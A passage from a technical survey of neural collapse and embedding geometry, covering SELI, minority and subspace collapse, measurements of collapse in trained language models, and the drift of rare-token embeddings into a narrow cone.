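The SELI table has singular values s and 1, so it attains this bound. The proof of the general theorem uses the same technique, and most of it is devoted to showing that the weights are always positive.

Unlike under minority collapse, the correct rare class here wins on each rare example by the same margin that A has on its own examples, even at R = 1,000,000, because the rare features point in almost opposite directions. A cosine near 1 between rare classifiers therefore does not establish minority collapse. Subtracting the mean of the rare classifiers before computing the cosine would reveal the difference, because the remaining parts of B and C point in exactly opposite directions. The shared component does not shift the vocabulary as a whole, because the three classifiers still sum to zero.

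### Many rare classes

The number of rare classes matters as much as the ratio. Let f be the fraction of classes that are frequent and K_B the number of rare ones. The theorem then gives a cosine between rare classifiers of

(fs − 1)/(fs − 1 + K_B), with s = √(f + (1 − f)R)

With five frequent and five rare classes, this is 0.34 at R = 100. With 25,000 of each, which together roughly match the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, it is 0.001 at R = 10,000 and 0.014 at R = 1,000,000. Any two rare classifiers are again √2 apart, but their shared component is tiny because it is divided among so many classes. If SELI described a large language model with two such frequency groups, the model's rare embeddings would be nearly perpendicular, and strong alignment among them would need another cause. Real vocabularies have a continuous range of frequencies, and their embeddings usually have too few dimensions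 for the theorem to apply, so this result is a guide to the effect of imbalance alone rather than a prediction of the geometry in real models.

### How closely networks approach the limit

With more than two classes and any imbalance, no positive amount of weight decay produces SELI exactly. If the logits were a multiple of Z, the gradient of the loss would also be a multiple of Z, and it could balance the penalty only if all of Z's singular values were equal. In the example, they are s and 1. They are equal when the classes are balanced, so the simplex frame appears at any weight decay weak enough to leave a nonzero solution.

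Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that the optimum approaches SELI in direction as weight decay goes to zero. They also prove that, when the loss is averaged over N examples, minority collapse cannot occur if the penalty is below 1/(2N). This is consistent with the exact merging threshold of √n_B/N, which is at least 1/N. Their numerical solutions approach SELI slowly, and more slowly as R rises.

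They then trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with five frequent and five rare classes, imbalance ratios R of 1, 5, 10 and 100, and the usual weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Over 350 passes, the dot products among classifiers and among features came closer to SELI than to the simplex frame. The fit was worst at R = 100, and worse for features than for classifiers, mainly because of the rare classes. On CIFAR-10 at R = 10, they also compared the ResNet's classifiers with the exact solutions for a range of penalties. SELI was the closest match, so the zero-decay limit can be a usable approximation in practice.

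Although the rare classes had distinct classifiers, the ResNet's test error on rare FashionMNIST classes rose from 6.7% at R = 1 to 28.6% at R = 100. Much of that rise may have nothing to do with geometry, because the total number of training images stayed the same while the number in each rare class fell from 2,525 to 50.

The theorem describes the best solution of the margin problem, but gradient descent is only known to approach a point that satisfies the problem's first-order conditions. It is still a conjecture that this point is always the best solution. With four classes and no weight decay, stochastic gradient descent on the free-features model itself kept moving towards SELI for 100,000 passes, but again slowly at high imbalance.

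### Contexts with several correct next tokens

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to contexts with several correct continuations. It gives each distinct context a single free feature, however often the context recurs, and uses the observed distribution of next tokens as its label. The lowest possible loss is then the entropy of those distributions.

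A context's support is the set of tokens that follow it at least once in the training data. Suppose again that "Once upon a time" is followed by a comma three times in four and by "there" otherwise. The relative probabilities of these two tokens match the data when the comma's logit exceeds that of "there" by log 3, about 1.1, so this gap need not change with further training. The word "cat" never follows, so its probability should be zero. No finite logit achieves that, so the gap between "cat" and the two observed tokens keeps growing.

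Zhao and colleagues prove that the whole table of logits divides in this way. As weight decay vanishes,

Z ≈ Z_freq + c · Z_supp, with c growing without limit

Z_freq stays bounded and sets the differences between logits within each support to log(p_z/p_z′), the log ratio of the observed probabilities. Z_supp is the table with the smallest nuclear norm in which all tokens in a context's support have equal logits, and these logits exceed those of all tokens outside the support by at least 1. Z_supp therefore depends on which tokens ever follow each context, but not on how often they do. Because c grows without limit, Z_supp alone determines the final directions of the output embeddings and context features. When every context has exactly one continuation, the problem for Z_supp becomes the margin problem from which SELI is derived.

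Contexts with the same support therefore end up with features pointing in the same direction, even if their next-token frequencies differ. Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse. A context followed by a comma 75% of the time and "there" 25% of the time would align with another that has the proportions reversed. Their predictions still differ because Z_freq encodes the frequencies. The logit differences this requires are bounded while the features grow without limit, so these differences no longer affect the angle between the features. The rare classifiers in the three-class example become nearly parallel for a similar reason, since the difference between them stays fixed in size while the part they share grows.

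### How frequency returns

Token frequency still matters even though the probabilities disappear from Z_supp, because the imbalance now depends on how many distinct contexts each token follows. A token that occurs ten times in a corpus can follow at most ten distinct contexts, while a comma can follow millions. Copying a document a thousand times would leave Z_supp unchanged, but adding new text in which the comma follows new contexts would increase the imbalance. When contexts are long, almost every occurrence of a token has a different context, so the number of distinct contexts nearly equals the number of occurrences and the original imbalance returns.

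The effect is easiest to see in an approximation to Z_supp. This is a table with a 1 wherever a token belongs to a context's support and a 0 elsewhere, from which each column's mean is then subtracted. If a context has n continuations in a vocabulary of V tokens, its entries become 1 − n/V and −n/V. This centred support table always satisfies the conditions on Z_supp, but its nuclear norm may not be the smallest possible. Zhao and colleagues show that the table is the exact solution if setting all its singular values to 1 makes every entry outside the supports negative. It is exact, for instance, when the contexts cover every possible support of a given size once, and the output embeddings then form a simplex frame.

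A rare token's row in this table is almost all −n/V, so the rows of two rare tokens are similar even if the tokens never follow the same context. For example, with 104 tokens and 400 contexts that have three continuations each, two tokens that each follow one context and share none have rows with a cosine of 0.22. If each follows 12 contexts, which is about average here, and they still share none, the cosine is −0.03.

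These row cosines are only a rough guide. The theory uses the square root of the matrix of dot products between rows, but Zhao and colleagues leave out the root in their fastest approximation because it is slow to compute. Omitting it exaggerates the strongest patterns. In the three-class example at R = 100, the cosine between the rare classifiers would be 0.91 instead of the exact value of 0.46.

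### The TinyStories experiment

To test the theory on text, Zhao and colleagues cut TinyStories down to the most frequent five-word contexts. This left about 3,050 examples, with roughly 400 distinct contexts and a vocabulary of 104 tokens. They trained a four-layer transformer with 128 feature dimensions until its loss was within about 10⁻⁴ of the entropy, 1.017 nats.

The cosines in the transformer closely resembled those in the free-features model trained on the same data, in the calculated Z_supp and in the centred support table. The logit differences within supports also approached the predicted log ratios while the vectors kept growing. Contexts such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had closely aligned features. Verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" had similar output embeddings, as did adjectives such as "furry" and "clever". The embeddings were therefore far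 from a simplex frame, because words differ in which contexts they share as well as in how common they are.

A larger run used 100 stories, 128 tokens and about 100,000 distinct contexts of length six, with a 12-layer transformer. Computing Z_supp would have taken too much compute at this size, so only the comparison with the centred support table was possible, and it again showed a similar structure. Neither run examined rare tokens separately, so the evidence is stronger for the theory as a whole than for its implications about rare tokens.

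Both transformers had more feature dimensions than vocabulary tokens, as the proofs require. Zhao and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the support tables of natural language admit solutions with far fewer dimensions, which would let them relax this condition. They also assume that gradient descent leads to the same geometry as vanishing weight decay, and they leave open the case of Adam, the optimiser most language models use. The proofs' least realistic requirement is that training continue until the loss reaches the entropy. Large models stop training long before that, so it also matters which parts of the geometry appear first.

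### The order in which structure appears

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) treats each pattern in the centred support table as a concept. In a small dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next mainly separates mammals from other animals. The model learns patterns faster when their singular values are larger. The paper bases this claim on a version of the free-features model trained with squared error, where training follows known equations for two-layer linear networks.

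Those equations are simple when training starts from small, aligned weights. If a pattern has singular value σ in the target table and strength a in the model so far, then

da/dt = 2a(σ − a)

While a is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2σ, so the time to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/σ. In the three-class example at R = 100, the pattern that separates A from the rare pair has σ = 8.2, while the one that separates B from C has σ = 1. A model would learn that an example belongs to a rare class in about an eighth of the time it takes to learn which one. In the meantime, the rare classifiers have most of their shared component and almost none of their difference, so they nearly coincide. This inference assumes squared error, and cross-entropy may change the timing. It shows that rare classifiers can look merged without any weight decay because training has been too short.

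The inputs, which the free-features model ignores, also shape the early phase. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, note that long contexts are almost always unique, so each has a single observed continuation and the theory predicts final features that reflect only the label. To see whether similarities in meaning survive, they trained transformers on small artificial languages. In one, each of eight labels stood for one of two colours combined with one of four shapes, and every input carried a unique ID so that no context repeated. After about 30 passes, the similarity between two features closely followed the number of attributes they shared. By 10,000 passes, the features had moved most of the way to a simplex frame, in which a red circle is as far from a red square as from a blue star. Larger models showed both phases more clearly, so a shortage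 of dimensions did not cause the early structure.

They reproduced this sequence in a much simpler model that sums the vectors of the input tokens and scales the result to length 1. Without the scaling, the model kept the similarities in meaning to the end. The final geometry can therefore depend on how the network builds its features, even when the labels and the loss stay the same.

A second language in *Structure Before Collapse* is closer to real text. Its sentences have subjects, verbs and objects, and its verb categories follow a Zipf distribution, so SELI is the appropriate label-driven reference. Similarities in meaning again appeared early and later weakened, but the features had not fully reached SELI after 10,000 passes. According to the paper, the likely reason is that training is less stable under the Zipf distribution, which would fit the slow convergence of the image networks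 at high imbalance. The measurements cover only context features, so how the output embeddings of the rare objects moved during training remains unknown.

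## Collapse measured in trained language models

The geometries derived so far come from free features, image networks and transformers with vocabularies of about a hundred tokens. Wu and Papyan looked for neural collapse in 230 small language models that they trained with a vocabulary of ordinary size. In the July 2026 preprint *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao measured 14 existing models and argued that collapse can never be complete in them. Both studies deal mainly with context features, so they give only indirect evidence about the output embeddings of rare tokens.

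### 230 models trained on children's stories

Wu and Papyan trained models on about 2.1 million synthetic stories from TinyStories, which gave 470 million next-token examples. Each token had 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. The models had 1 to 12 layers, 64 to 1,024 feature dimensions and 3.4 to 205 million parameters. Training lasted up to ten passes over the data, with a weight decay of 0.0005 or 0.1. Wu and Papyan preferred synthetic stories because models of this size struggled to write coherent sentences after training on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

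Each token's class mean is the average of the context features at all positions where that token came next. The plain average of all the class means was then subtracted from each one, so a token with twenty examples influenced the centre as much as one with a million. Several of the measures are coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The table gives each measure's correlation with validation loss as R², the share of the variation in loss that a straight-line fit accounts for.

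| Property | Measure | R², all models | R², 21 seeds | p-value, 21 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features gather at class means | Spread within two classes relative to the distance between their means | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Class means have equal lengths | Variation in log length | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Class means have equal angles | Variation in pairwise cosines | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Class means spread evenly over a sphere | Variation in log distances | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
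| Output embeddings line up with class means | Average cosine | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| All tokens are equally well aligned | Variation in that cosine | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| The nearest class mean gives the model's prediction | Rate of agreement | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Most of the measures moved towards collapse as the models grew and trained for longer. The spread within classes fell more with width than with depth, and kept falling for about six training passes. The variation in angles instead rose with scale, so the 0.79 in the table appears to reflect better models moving away from equal angles. The average cosine between an output embedding and its class mean was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 and showed no meaningful trend with width or depth.

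Even the best models were far from collapsed. The nearest class mean matched the model's top prediction at only about 10–30% of validation positions, though this is much better than chance. A weight decay of 0.1 brought the models closer to collapse than 0.0005 did. An earlier set of models trained without weight decay gave nearly the same results as those trained with 0.0005.

Larger and longer-trained models have both lower loss and more collapse, so the correlations in the first column are not evidence that one contributes to the other. To hold size fixed, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of a two-layer model for one pass each, changing only the order of the data. Five of the seven correlations had p-values below 0.05. Three of these, for even spread, alignment and agreement, also meet the stricter threshold appropriate for seven tests, 0.05/7 or about 0.007. Gathering at class means, which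 had the strongest correlation across all models, does not. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) applied similar measures to language models corrected for social bias and found them more collapsed than the originals.

### Spread, feature size and rare tokens

The measure of spread has a further problem. For tokens c and c′ with class means μ and within-class variances σ², it is

(σ_c² + σ_c′²) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖⁴)

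The usual version divides by the squared distance, but Wu and Papyan divide by its fourth power to give more weight to pairs that are hard to separate. Doubling every feature therefore multiplies the numerator by 4 and the denominator by 16, which cuts the measure to a quarter without changing the arrangement. The class means in their models grew longer with width and training, so some unknown part of the fall in spread must come from this growth.

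Abrahao made the same mistake in an earlier version of his work, which he withdrew before review. Using the fourth power, he had found a 145-fold improvement from the smallest to the largest model in Pythia, a family of openly released language models. The feature dimension grows eightfold over that range, from 512 to 4,096, and the square of that ratio alone accounts for a factor of 64. With the usual version of the measure, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. He did not recompute the measure for Wu and Papyan's models.

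Wu and Papyan do not break these measures down by token frequency. Their averages count each token equally, so they mostly describe the rarer part of the vocabulary, where tokens can look more collapsed than they are because they have few examples. A token with a single example has a measured spread of zero. With n independent examples, the measured variance is on average 1 − 1/n of the true variance, and the error in the class mean tends to increase its distance from other means.

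Wu and Papyan list results for some individual tokens in their largest and longest-trained model. One list covers several dozen English first names, most of which have roughly half the average spread. The other covers fifteen homonyms, such as "bank" and "light". The centred class means of these homonyms have an average length of 81, compared with 107 for the whole vocabulary. They attribute the difference to conflicting meanings but did not control for frequency, which is also related to the length of class means.

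### Why an average cosine near −1/(K−1) is uninformative

The simplex frame has a pairwise cosine of −1/(K−1), so it is tempting to treat an average cosine near this value as evidence of one. Abrahao proves that centring alone produces it. Take any K vectors and subtract their mean. The centred vectors ṽ_1, …, ṽ_K sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

0 = Σ_k ‖ṽ_k‖² + Σ_{j≠k} ṽ_j · ṽ_k

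The second sum has K(K−1) terms, so the average dot product between different vectors is −1/(K−1) times the average squared length. If all the centred vectors have the same length, the average cosine is −1/(K−1), whatever their arrangement.

Four classes could merge into two pairs without changing the average pairwise cosine between their vectors. Four vectors pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron have an average cosine of −1/3. Four vectors pointing to the corners of a square have the same average, with four cosines of 0 and two of −1. If two identical vectors point left and two point right, two cosines are 1 and four are −1, which also average −1/3.

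The identity removes the main evidence for Abrahao's earlier claim that ten categories of tokens form a simplex frame. Their average cosine was about −0.10 against an ideal of −0.111, but random groupings of the same tokens scored as well or better. The identity also weakens the evidence from Wu and Papyan's average cosines, which levelled off at around 0.001 as models grew. In the model with the homonyms, the average was 0.0005, whereas centred class means of equal length would give −0.00003. This difference shows only that the class means have unequal lengths. The variation in Wu and Papyan's cosines does depend on the arrangement, but the coefficient of variation divides it by an average that centring keeps close to zero, which may be why the plotted values reach the thousands.

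The original evidence for neural collapse is stronger, because Papyan and colleagues showed that the angles between all pairs of class means became equal, which centring does not guarantee. When centred class means have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, the cosine between each pair must be −1/(K−1). The cosines that Fang and colleagues used to detect minority collapse also remain informative, because they averaged over the rare classifiers alone, and these need not sum to zero.

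### Where the variance of context features lies

Abrahao measured how the total variance of context features, rather than their cosines, divides into three parts: the variation among contexts that precede the same token, the distance of each token's class mean from the centre of its category, and the distance of the category centres from the overall mean. Each part is expressed as a share of the total, so rescaling the features does not change the results.

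He applied this to four GPT-2, seven Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He took the features from the second-to-last layer, using text from WikiText-103. A clustering algorithm sorted the class means into ten categories, which partly matched parts of speech.

| Model | Context within a token | Token identity within a category | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
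| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

GPT-2 XL is a degenerate case in which the category centres lie almost on one line. In the other 13 models, differences in context between occurrences of the same token accounted for 79–91% of the variance, token identity for 4–13% and category for 4–12%. Under neural collapse, context would account for none of the variance. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size within any family, which is evidence against the idea that larger models come closer to collapse.

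These measurements cover about 500 frequent tokens. A larger extraction with 24,000 to 26,000 tokens gave similar shares, but both excluded tokens that appeared as the next token fewer than 50 times. The shares also weight each token by its number of occurrences, so frequent tokens dominate the results.

The categories may partly be an artifact of clustering, because a clustering algorithm finds compact groups in any stretched cloud of points. For comparison, Abrahao clustered random clouds with the same overall covariance as the real class means. The advantage over shuffled groups was only 1.1 to 1.75 times as large for the real clusters as for the random ones. He calls this a lower bound on the learned structure, because the covariance itself partly reflects the categories. Grouping by part of speech, which involves no clustering, divided the variance in qualitatively the same way.

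### Category structure over the course of training

Abrahao tracked the same shares through the saved checkpoints of six Pythia models, with each token's category fixed in advance. For the first 16 steps, each of about two million tokens, the category share stayed near its starting value of 3%. It rose sharply between steps 32 and 64, peaked at 15–21% within the first 512 steps, and then fell to around 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000 in most sizes. In four of the six models, the share later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8; in Pythia-160M, it went from 6.5% at step 4,000 to 11.4% at the end. The largest model, measured at widely spaced checkpoints, recovered only slightly. Pythia-1B ended at 4.6% without a real recovery, and Abrahao does not know why.

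He then set four criteria in advance for OLMo-2-1B, a model from a different family, and the model met three of them. The category share was 0.2% at the start, 20.1% after about one billion tokens, 8.3% after 21 billion, 12.4% after 1.3 trillion and 10.8% after 4 trillion. The fourth criterion required the ratio of spread to distance to end training at 1.3 times its early minimum or higher, but it ended at 1.21 times.

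In the artificial languages of *Structure Before Collapse*, by contrast, Zhao and colleagues saw similarities in meaning emerge early and then fade. Both results can be right, since the artificial languages had one correct label for every input and their models trained for 10,000 passes. The partial return was measured in real pretraining, but it does not show what a language model would do if training continued for as long as the theory assumes.

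### Number of types and total frequency

To explain the arrangement of categories, Abrahao asks how weight decay acts on a group of output embeddings. Let S be a category with |S| different tokens, or types, and let w̄ be the mean of their output embeddings. Write each embedding as w̄ + δ_c, where the differences δ_c sum to zero. Then

Σ_{c∈S} ‖w_c‖² = |S| · ‖w̄‖² + Σ_{c∈S} ‖δ_c‖²

The left side is the quantity that weight decay penalises. A shift shared by a whole category is added to each of that category's rows in the weight matrix, so the penalty on it is proportional to the number of types in the category. How often those tokens occur affects only the loss. For a shared component of a given length, the penalty is therefore a hundred times as large for a category of 1,000 obscure fragments as for a category of ten punctuation marks, even if the punctuation marks are far more common.

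The identity is exact for any model, but reducing next-token prediction to a smaller problem with one class per category requires assuming that context does not affect the choice of token within a category and that the tokens in each category are equally frequent. Under these assumptions the best δ_c are all zero, so the output embeddings in a category coincide. They coincide because context does not help predict which token in the category comes next, so the same would happen to frequent tokens. Abrahao proves the reduction but also shows that trained models violate the first assumption.

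With only two categories, the solution is simple. Adding the same vector to every output embedding changes none of the probabilities, so weight decay selects the version with the smallest total squared length, in which all the embeddings sum to zero. Hence

|S_1| w̄_1 + |S_2| w̄_2 = 0, so ‖w̄_1‖ / ‖w̄_2‖ = |S_2| / |S_1|

If one category has 1,000 types and the other 100, the second category's mean is ten times as long, regardless of their total frequencies. Abrahao also derives the solution for more than two categories as weight decay approaches zero. This solution is a variant of SELI in which type count still largely determines the order of the lengths and total frequency has a secondary effect.

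In four trained models, Abrahao found that categories with more types had shorter mean output embeddings, in all 24 combinations of model, text sample and number of categories. The lengths fell much more slowly with type count than the two-category formula predicts. Simple averaging could also produce this result. The mean of n unrelated vectors has a length proportional to 1/√n, so larger random groups would also have shorter means. Abrahao used shuffled groups as controls for the context features but describes none for this test. He also acknowledges that he would need models trained without weight decay to attribute the pattern to it.

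### Shorter feature means for frequent categories

In all 14 models, the context features of categories that accounted for more of the text had centres closer to the overall mean, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.83. This is compatible with the results of Dang and colleagues and Thrampoulidis and colleagues, in which larger classes have longer vectors, because those results concern classifiers and Abrahao measured features. In the three-class SELI example with R = 100, the frequent class has a classifier 1.7 times as long as a rare one, but its feature is only 0.4 times as long.

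Part of the pattern also follows from how Abrahao measured distance. The distances are taken from a frequency-weighted mean, which lies closer to a category that makes up most of the text. If two categories account for 90% and 10% of the text, the larger one must be nine times closer to the mean. More frequent individual tokens also had shorter centred class means in every model, with correlations between frequency and length of −0.25 to −0.38.

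Abrahao shuffled tokens between categories while keeping each category's size and mix of frequencies. The shuffled categories had an average correlation of −0.44, compared with −0.61 for the real ones, so about 70% of the pattern can arise without category structure. The real correlation was stronger than the shuffled average in 13 of 14 models, which is modest evidence for an effect beyond category size and token frequency. His two-category solution does not explain the remainder, because it gives frequency only a secondary role.

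### The information floor

The title of Abrahao's preprint refers to a theorem about a choice between two tokens, a and b. For contexts in which one of them comes next, let q(h) be the model's probability of a, given that the token is a or b. The softmax makes q a logistic function of u · h, where u = w_a − w_b. If the context features h were all identical, q would be constant and the model could not use context to choose between the tokens. The theorem uses this fact to derive a lower bound on how far the features must spread.

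Let q̄ be the average of q, and let D be the average squared distance of the features from their mean. Let I be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from q̄, which is the information, in nats, that context provides about the choice. The proof has three steps:

1. The divergence is at most (q − q̄)²/(q̄(1 − q̄)), so the variance of q is at least q̄(1 − q̄)I.
2. The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so the variance of q is at most 1/16 of the variance of u · h.
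3. The variance of u · h is at most ‖u‖²D.

Together they give

‖u‖² D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I

Suppose the tokens are "he" and "she", and the model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. Then q̄ is 0.5, I is 0.37 nats, and ‖u‖²D must be at least 1.47. The actual variance of u · h is 4.8, since the logit difference is 2.2 in half the contexts and −2.2 in the other half.

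Abrahao tested the lower bound on 286 token pairs, taking the dominant pair in each category across four models and several groupings. The variance of the logit difference exceeded the bound for every pair, typically by a factor of 21. Because the bound is proved, it must hold if the calculation is correct, so this result confirms the measurements more than the theory. The variance also had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the information I, but a close relationship is expected because both are calculated from the same logits.

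A less circular test compared the distances between class means within a category with how much information context provided about the choice of token. The distances tended to be larger where context provided more information, in all 16 combinations of four models and four groupings. For categories based on parts of speech, the information estimated from one model also predicted the distances in another, with a median rank correlation of 0.76. The total variance within a category showed no such relationship. Abrahao notes that the theorem does not predict this contrast, because it limits only the total variance.

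The theorem also proves less than the title suggests, because it rules out only the collapse of a category to a point. It still allows each token's features to collapse to their own class mean. If all contexts before "he" shared one feature and all contexts before "she" shared another, the inequality would still hold, because D measures the spread over both tokens together. The ambiguity of language prevents this kind of collapse, since a context that is sometimes followed by a comma and sometimes by "there" has only one feature, which cannot lie at two different class means. Abrahao interprets the large variance within tokens as stored context, which is plausible but goes beyond what he proves. For categories with more than two tokens, the floor is a conjecture, and he expects it to be weaker by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 for categories of about 500 tokens.

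### Output embeddings of rare tokens

The same inequality applies directly to minority collapse. If w_a and w_b have merged, then u is zero and so is I, which means the model makes no use of context in choosing between the two tokens. Conversely, for any positive I, the distance between the output embeddings must satisfy

‖w_a − w_b‖² ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / D

Measuring I over pairs of rare tokens would therefore test directly for merging, and a large shared component in the embeddings would not distort the result. Abrahao's 286 pairs are not such a test, because they consist of the leading tokens in each category. His other results on output embeddings use category means, in which differences between individual tokens cancel out. Wu and Papyan compared each output embedding with class means, but not with the other output embeddings. So neither study shows whether the output embeddings of rare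 tokens merge.

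## How rare-token embeddings drift in a common direction

Minority collapse was predicted as the end state of training. Researchers studying language models started from the observation that the embeddings of trained models lay in a narrow cone, and looked for the cause in how rare-token embeddings move during training. Their explanation is based on the push that an output embedding receives whenever another token is the target.

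### A push that rare tokens have in common

When neither of two rare tokens, a and b, is the target at a position, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves w_a by −ηp_a h and w_b by −ηp_b h. Both vectors move in the direction of −h and differ only in how far they move. This happens at nearly every position, because rare tokens are seldom the target.

If p_a varies little between contexts, the average push on w_a is about −p_a h̄, where h̄ is the average context feature. Rare tokens therefore drift together only if h̄ is well away from zero. The pushes would mostly cancel if the features pointed evenly in all directions, but the directions of hidden states in trained transformers are usually very uneven.

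The push has less effect on the difference between two rare tokens' embeddings. It changes w_a − w_b by −η(p_a − p_b)h, which is zero when the model assigns both tokens the same probability. The embeddings can therefore keep much of their initial difference while their shared component grows. If their individual components are nearly perpendicular, the cosine between the embeddings reaches about 0.5 when the shared component is as long as the individual ones and about 0.9 when it is three times as long.

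Under plain gradient descent, the drift slows over time. Suppose every context had the feature h̄, the token were never the target, and the other logits stayed fixed. A small initial probability p₀ would then fall to about p₀/(1 + ηp₀‖h̄‖²t) after t steps, so each tenfold drop would eventually take ten times as many steps as the one before. A token that occasionally occurs stops drifting earlier, when the pull from contexts where it is the target balances the push from the others.

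### Tokens that never occur

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, analysed the extreme case of a token u that is in the vocabulary but never in the training text. With all other parameters fixed, its embedding solves

minimise over w_u: (1/N) Σ_i log(exp(w_u · h_i) + C_i)

where C_i is the sum of the exponentials of the other logits at position i. Each term gets smaller as w_u · h_i falls. Suppose there is a vector v with v · h_i < 0 for every context feature, which Gao and colleagues call a uniformly negative direction. Moving w_u along v then lowers every term at once, towards the limit log C_i. No finite embedding reaches that limit, so without weight decay the embedding grows forever.

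Such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the features, which is the set of their weighted averages with non-negative weights. If some weighted average of the features is zero, the same average of the numbers v · h_i is also zero, so they cannot all be negative. Conversely, if the origin lies outside the hull, some plane through the origin has the whole hull strictly on one side, and the perpendicular pointing away from the hull is a uniformly negative direction.

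The uniformly negative directions form a convex set, which can be narrow or wide. If the features fill a circular cone that extends θ degrees from its axis, these directions fill an opposite cone that extends 90 − θ degrees from its own axis. The cone for unused tokens therefore extends only 10 degrees when the features spread up to 80 degrees, but it is wide when the features are tightly bunched. With such a wide cone, the common drift comes from the updates, since each one is a negative multiple of some feature.

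Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalisation practically guarantees the hull condition. This operation shifts and scales the coordinates of each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies coordinate j by a learned gain g_j and adds a learned bias b_j. The sum of (h_j − b_j)/g_j over the coordinates is therefore always zero, which means that

Σ_j h_j/g_j = Σ_j b_j/g_j

for every feature. All features lie on one plane, and it misses the origin unless the right-hand side is exactly zero, which training is unlikely to produce.

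But the plane can be very close to the origin. With 512 dimensions, gains of 1 and small biases that average 0.01, it passes 0.23 from the origin, while the features are about 23 long. The direction perpendicular to the plane then has a cosine of only about −0.01 with each feature, so moving an embedding along it barely changes the logits. The condition guarantees that a uniformly negative direction exists, but does not determine how quickly an embedding will move along one. The argument also does not apply to the Llama models, which use a normalisation without mean subtraction or bias.

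### From unused tokens to rare ones

To extend the result to tokens that do occur, Gao and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. Most sentences do not contain the rare token, and on those it behaves like an unused one. A small fraction ε of sentences do contain it. The loss on the first part is convex in the token's embedding. Assume that it curves upwards by at least α in every direction, which gives it a single minimum, and that the loss on the second part stays within ±B and never curves downwards by more than β. If ε is less than α/(α + β), adding the second part moves the minimum by a squared distance of at most

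4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, so their minima on the first part are almost the same. So by the bound, both embeddings lie near the same point.

How near depends mostly on α. The loss contributes a curvature of only p(1 − p)‖h‖² in the direction of h, which is tiny for a rare token, so α has to come mainly from weight decay. Suppose that α is 10⁻⁴, B is 10 nats and β is zero, its most favourable value. Gao and colleagues trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs. For a token in one of those pairs, the upper bound on the distance is 0.3. For a token in a hundred, it is 3, which is more than the greatest possible distance between two vectors of length 1. With these values, the theorem is useful only for tokens that occur in about ten sentences or fewer. It also assumes that all other parameters are fixed, which excludes any effect of rare tokens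 on the features.

### The narrow cone and the cosine regulariser

The observation behind this theory came from a Transformer that Gao and colleagues trained to translate English into German, with tied input and output embeddings. When they projected its embeddings onto two dimensions with a singular value decomposition, the points lay in a narrow cone to one side of the origin. Almost all pairs of embeddings had a positive cosine similarity. Embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method for learning word vectors, surrounded the origin, as did the classifier vectors of a small network trained on handwritten digits. The digit network is a weak comparison because it has only ten classes of roughly equal size.

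As a remedy, Gao and colleagues added the average cosine between embeddings to the loss. Writing ŵ_v for an embedding scaled to length 1 and V for the vocabulary size, the penalty is

(γ/V²) Σ_{u≠v} ŵ_u · ŵ_v = γ(‖(1/V) Σ_v ŵ_v‖² − 1/V)

By the earlier relation between the average cosine and the mean, the regulariser penalises only the length of the mean normalised embedding, and computing it takes time proportional to V. Two tight clusters of equal size on opposite sides of the origin would minimise it.

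With γ = 1, scores improved on every task. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with reference translations, and higher scores are better.

| Model and task | Measure | Standard | With cosine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, WikiText-2 | Perplexity | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| The same, with a cache of recent words | Perplexity | 52.0 | 50.0 |
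| Base Transformer, English to German | BLEU | 27.30 | 28.38 |
| Big Transformer, English to German | BLEU | 28.40 | 28.94 |
| Base Transformer, German to English | BLEU | 31.00 | 31.93 |

The embeddings also spread around the origin, and their singular values became more equal. Gao and colleagues report one score per setting, with no measure of variation between random seeds and no breakdown by token frequency. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later argued in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* (2020) that the penalty is insufficient, and proved that degeneration can still occur under certain conditions.

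### A narrow cone or a shifted cloud

*Too Much in Common* (Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, 2021) describes this effect as a shift of the whole cloud of embeddings. A shifted cloud can look like a cone in a plot, because a ball of radius r whose centre is a distance m from the origin fits inside a cone with half-angle arcsin(r/m), which is about 19 degrees when m is three times r. The shift doesn't change the distances between the points.

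Gao and colleagues argue that a narrow cone limits how well the output layer can separate tokens, but the effect depends on which tokens shift. Shifting the entire vocabulary by the same vector doesn't change the output probabilities, though with tied weights it does change the input. If only the rare tokens shift, by a vector c, all their logits change by c · h, where h is the hidden state. That change can be useful, because a model without output biases has to use some direction of this kind to encode that rare tokens are rare.

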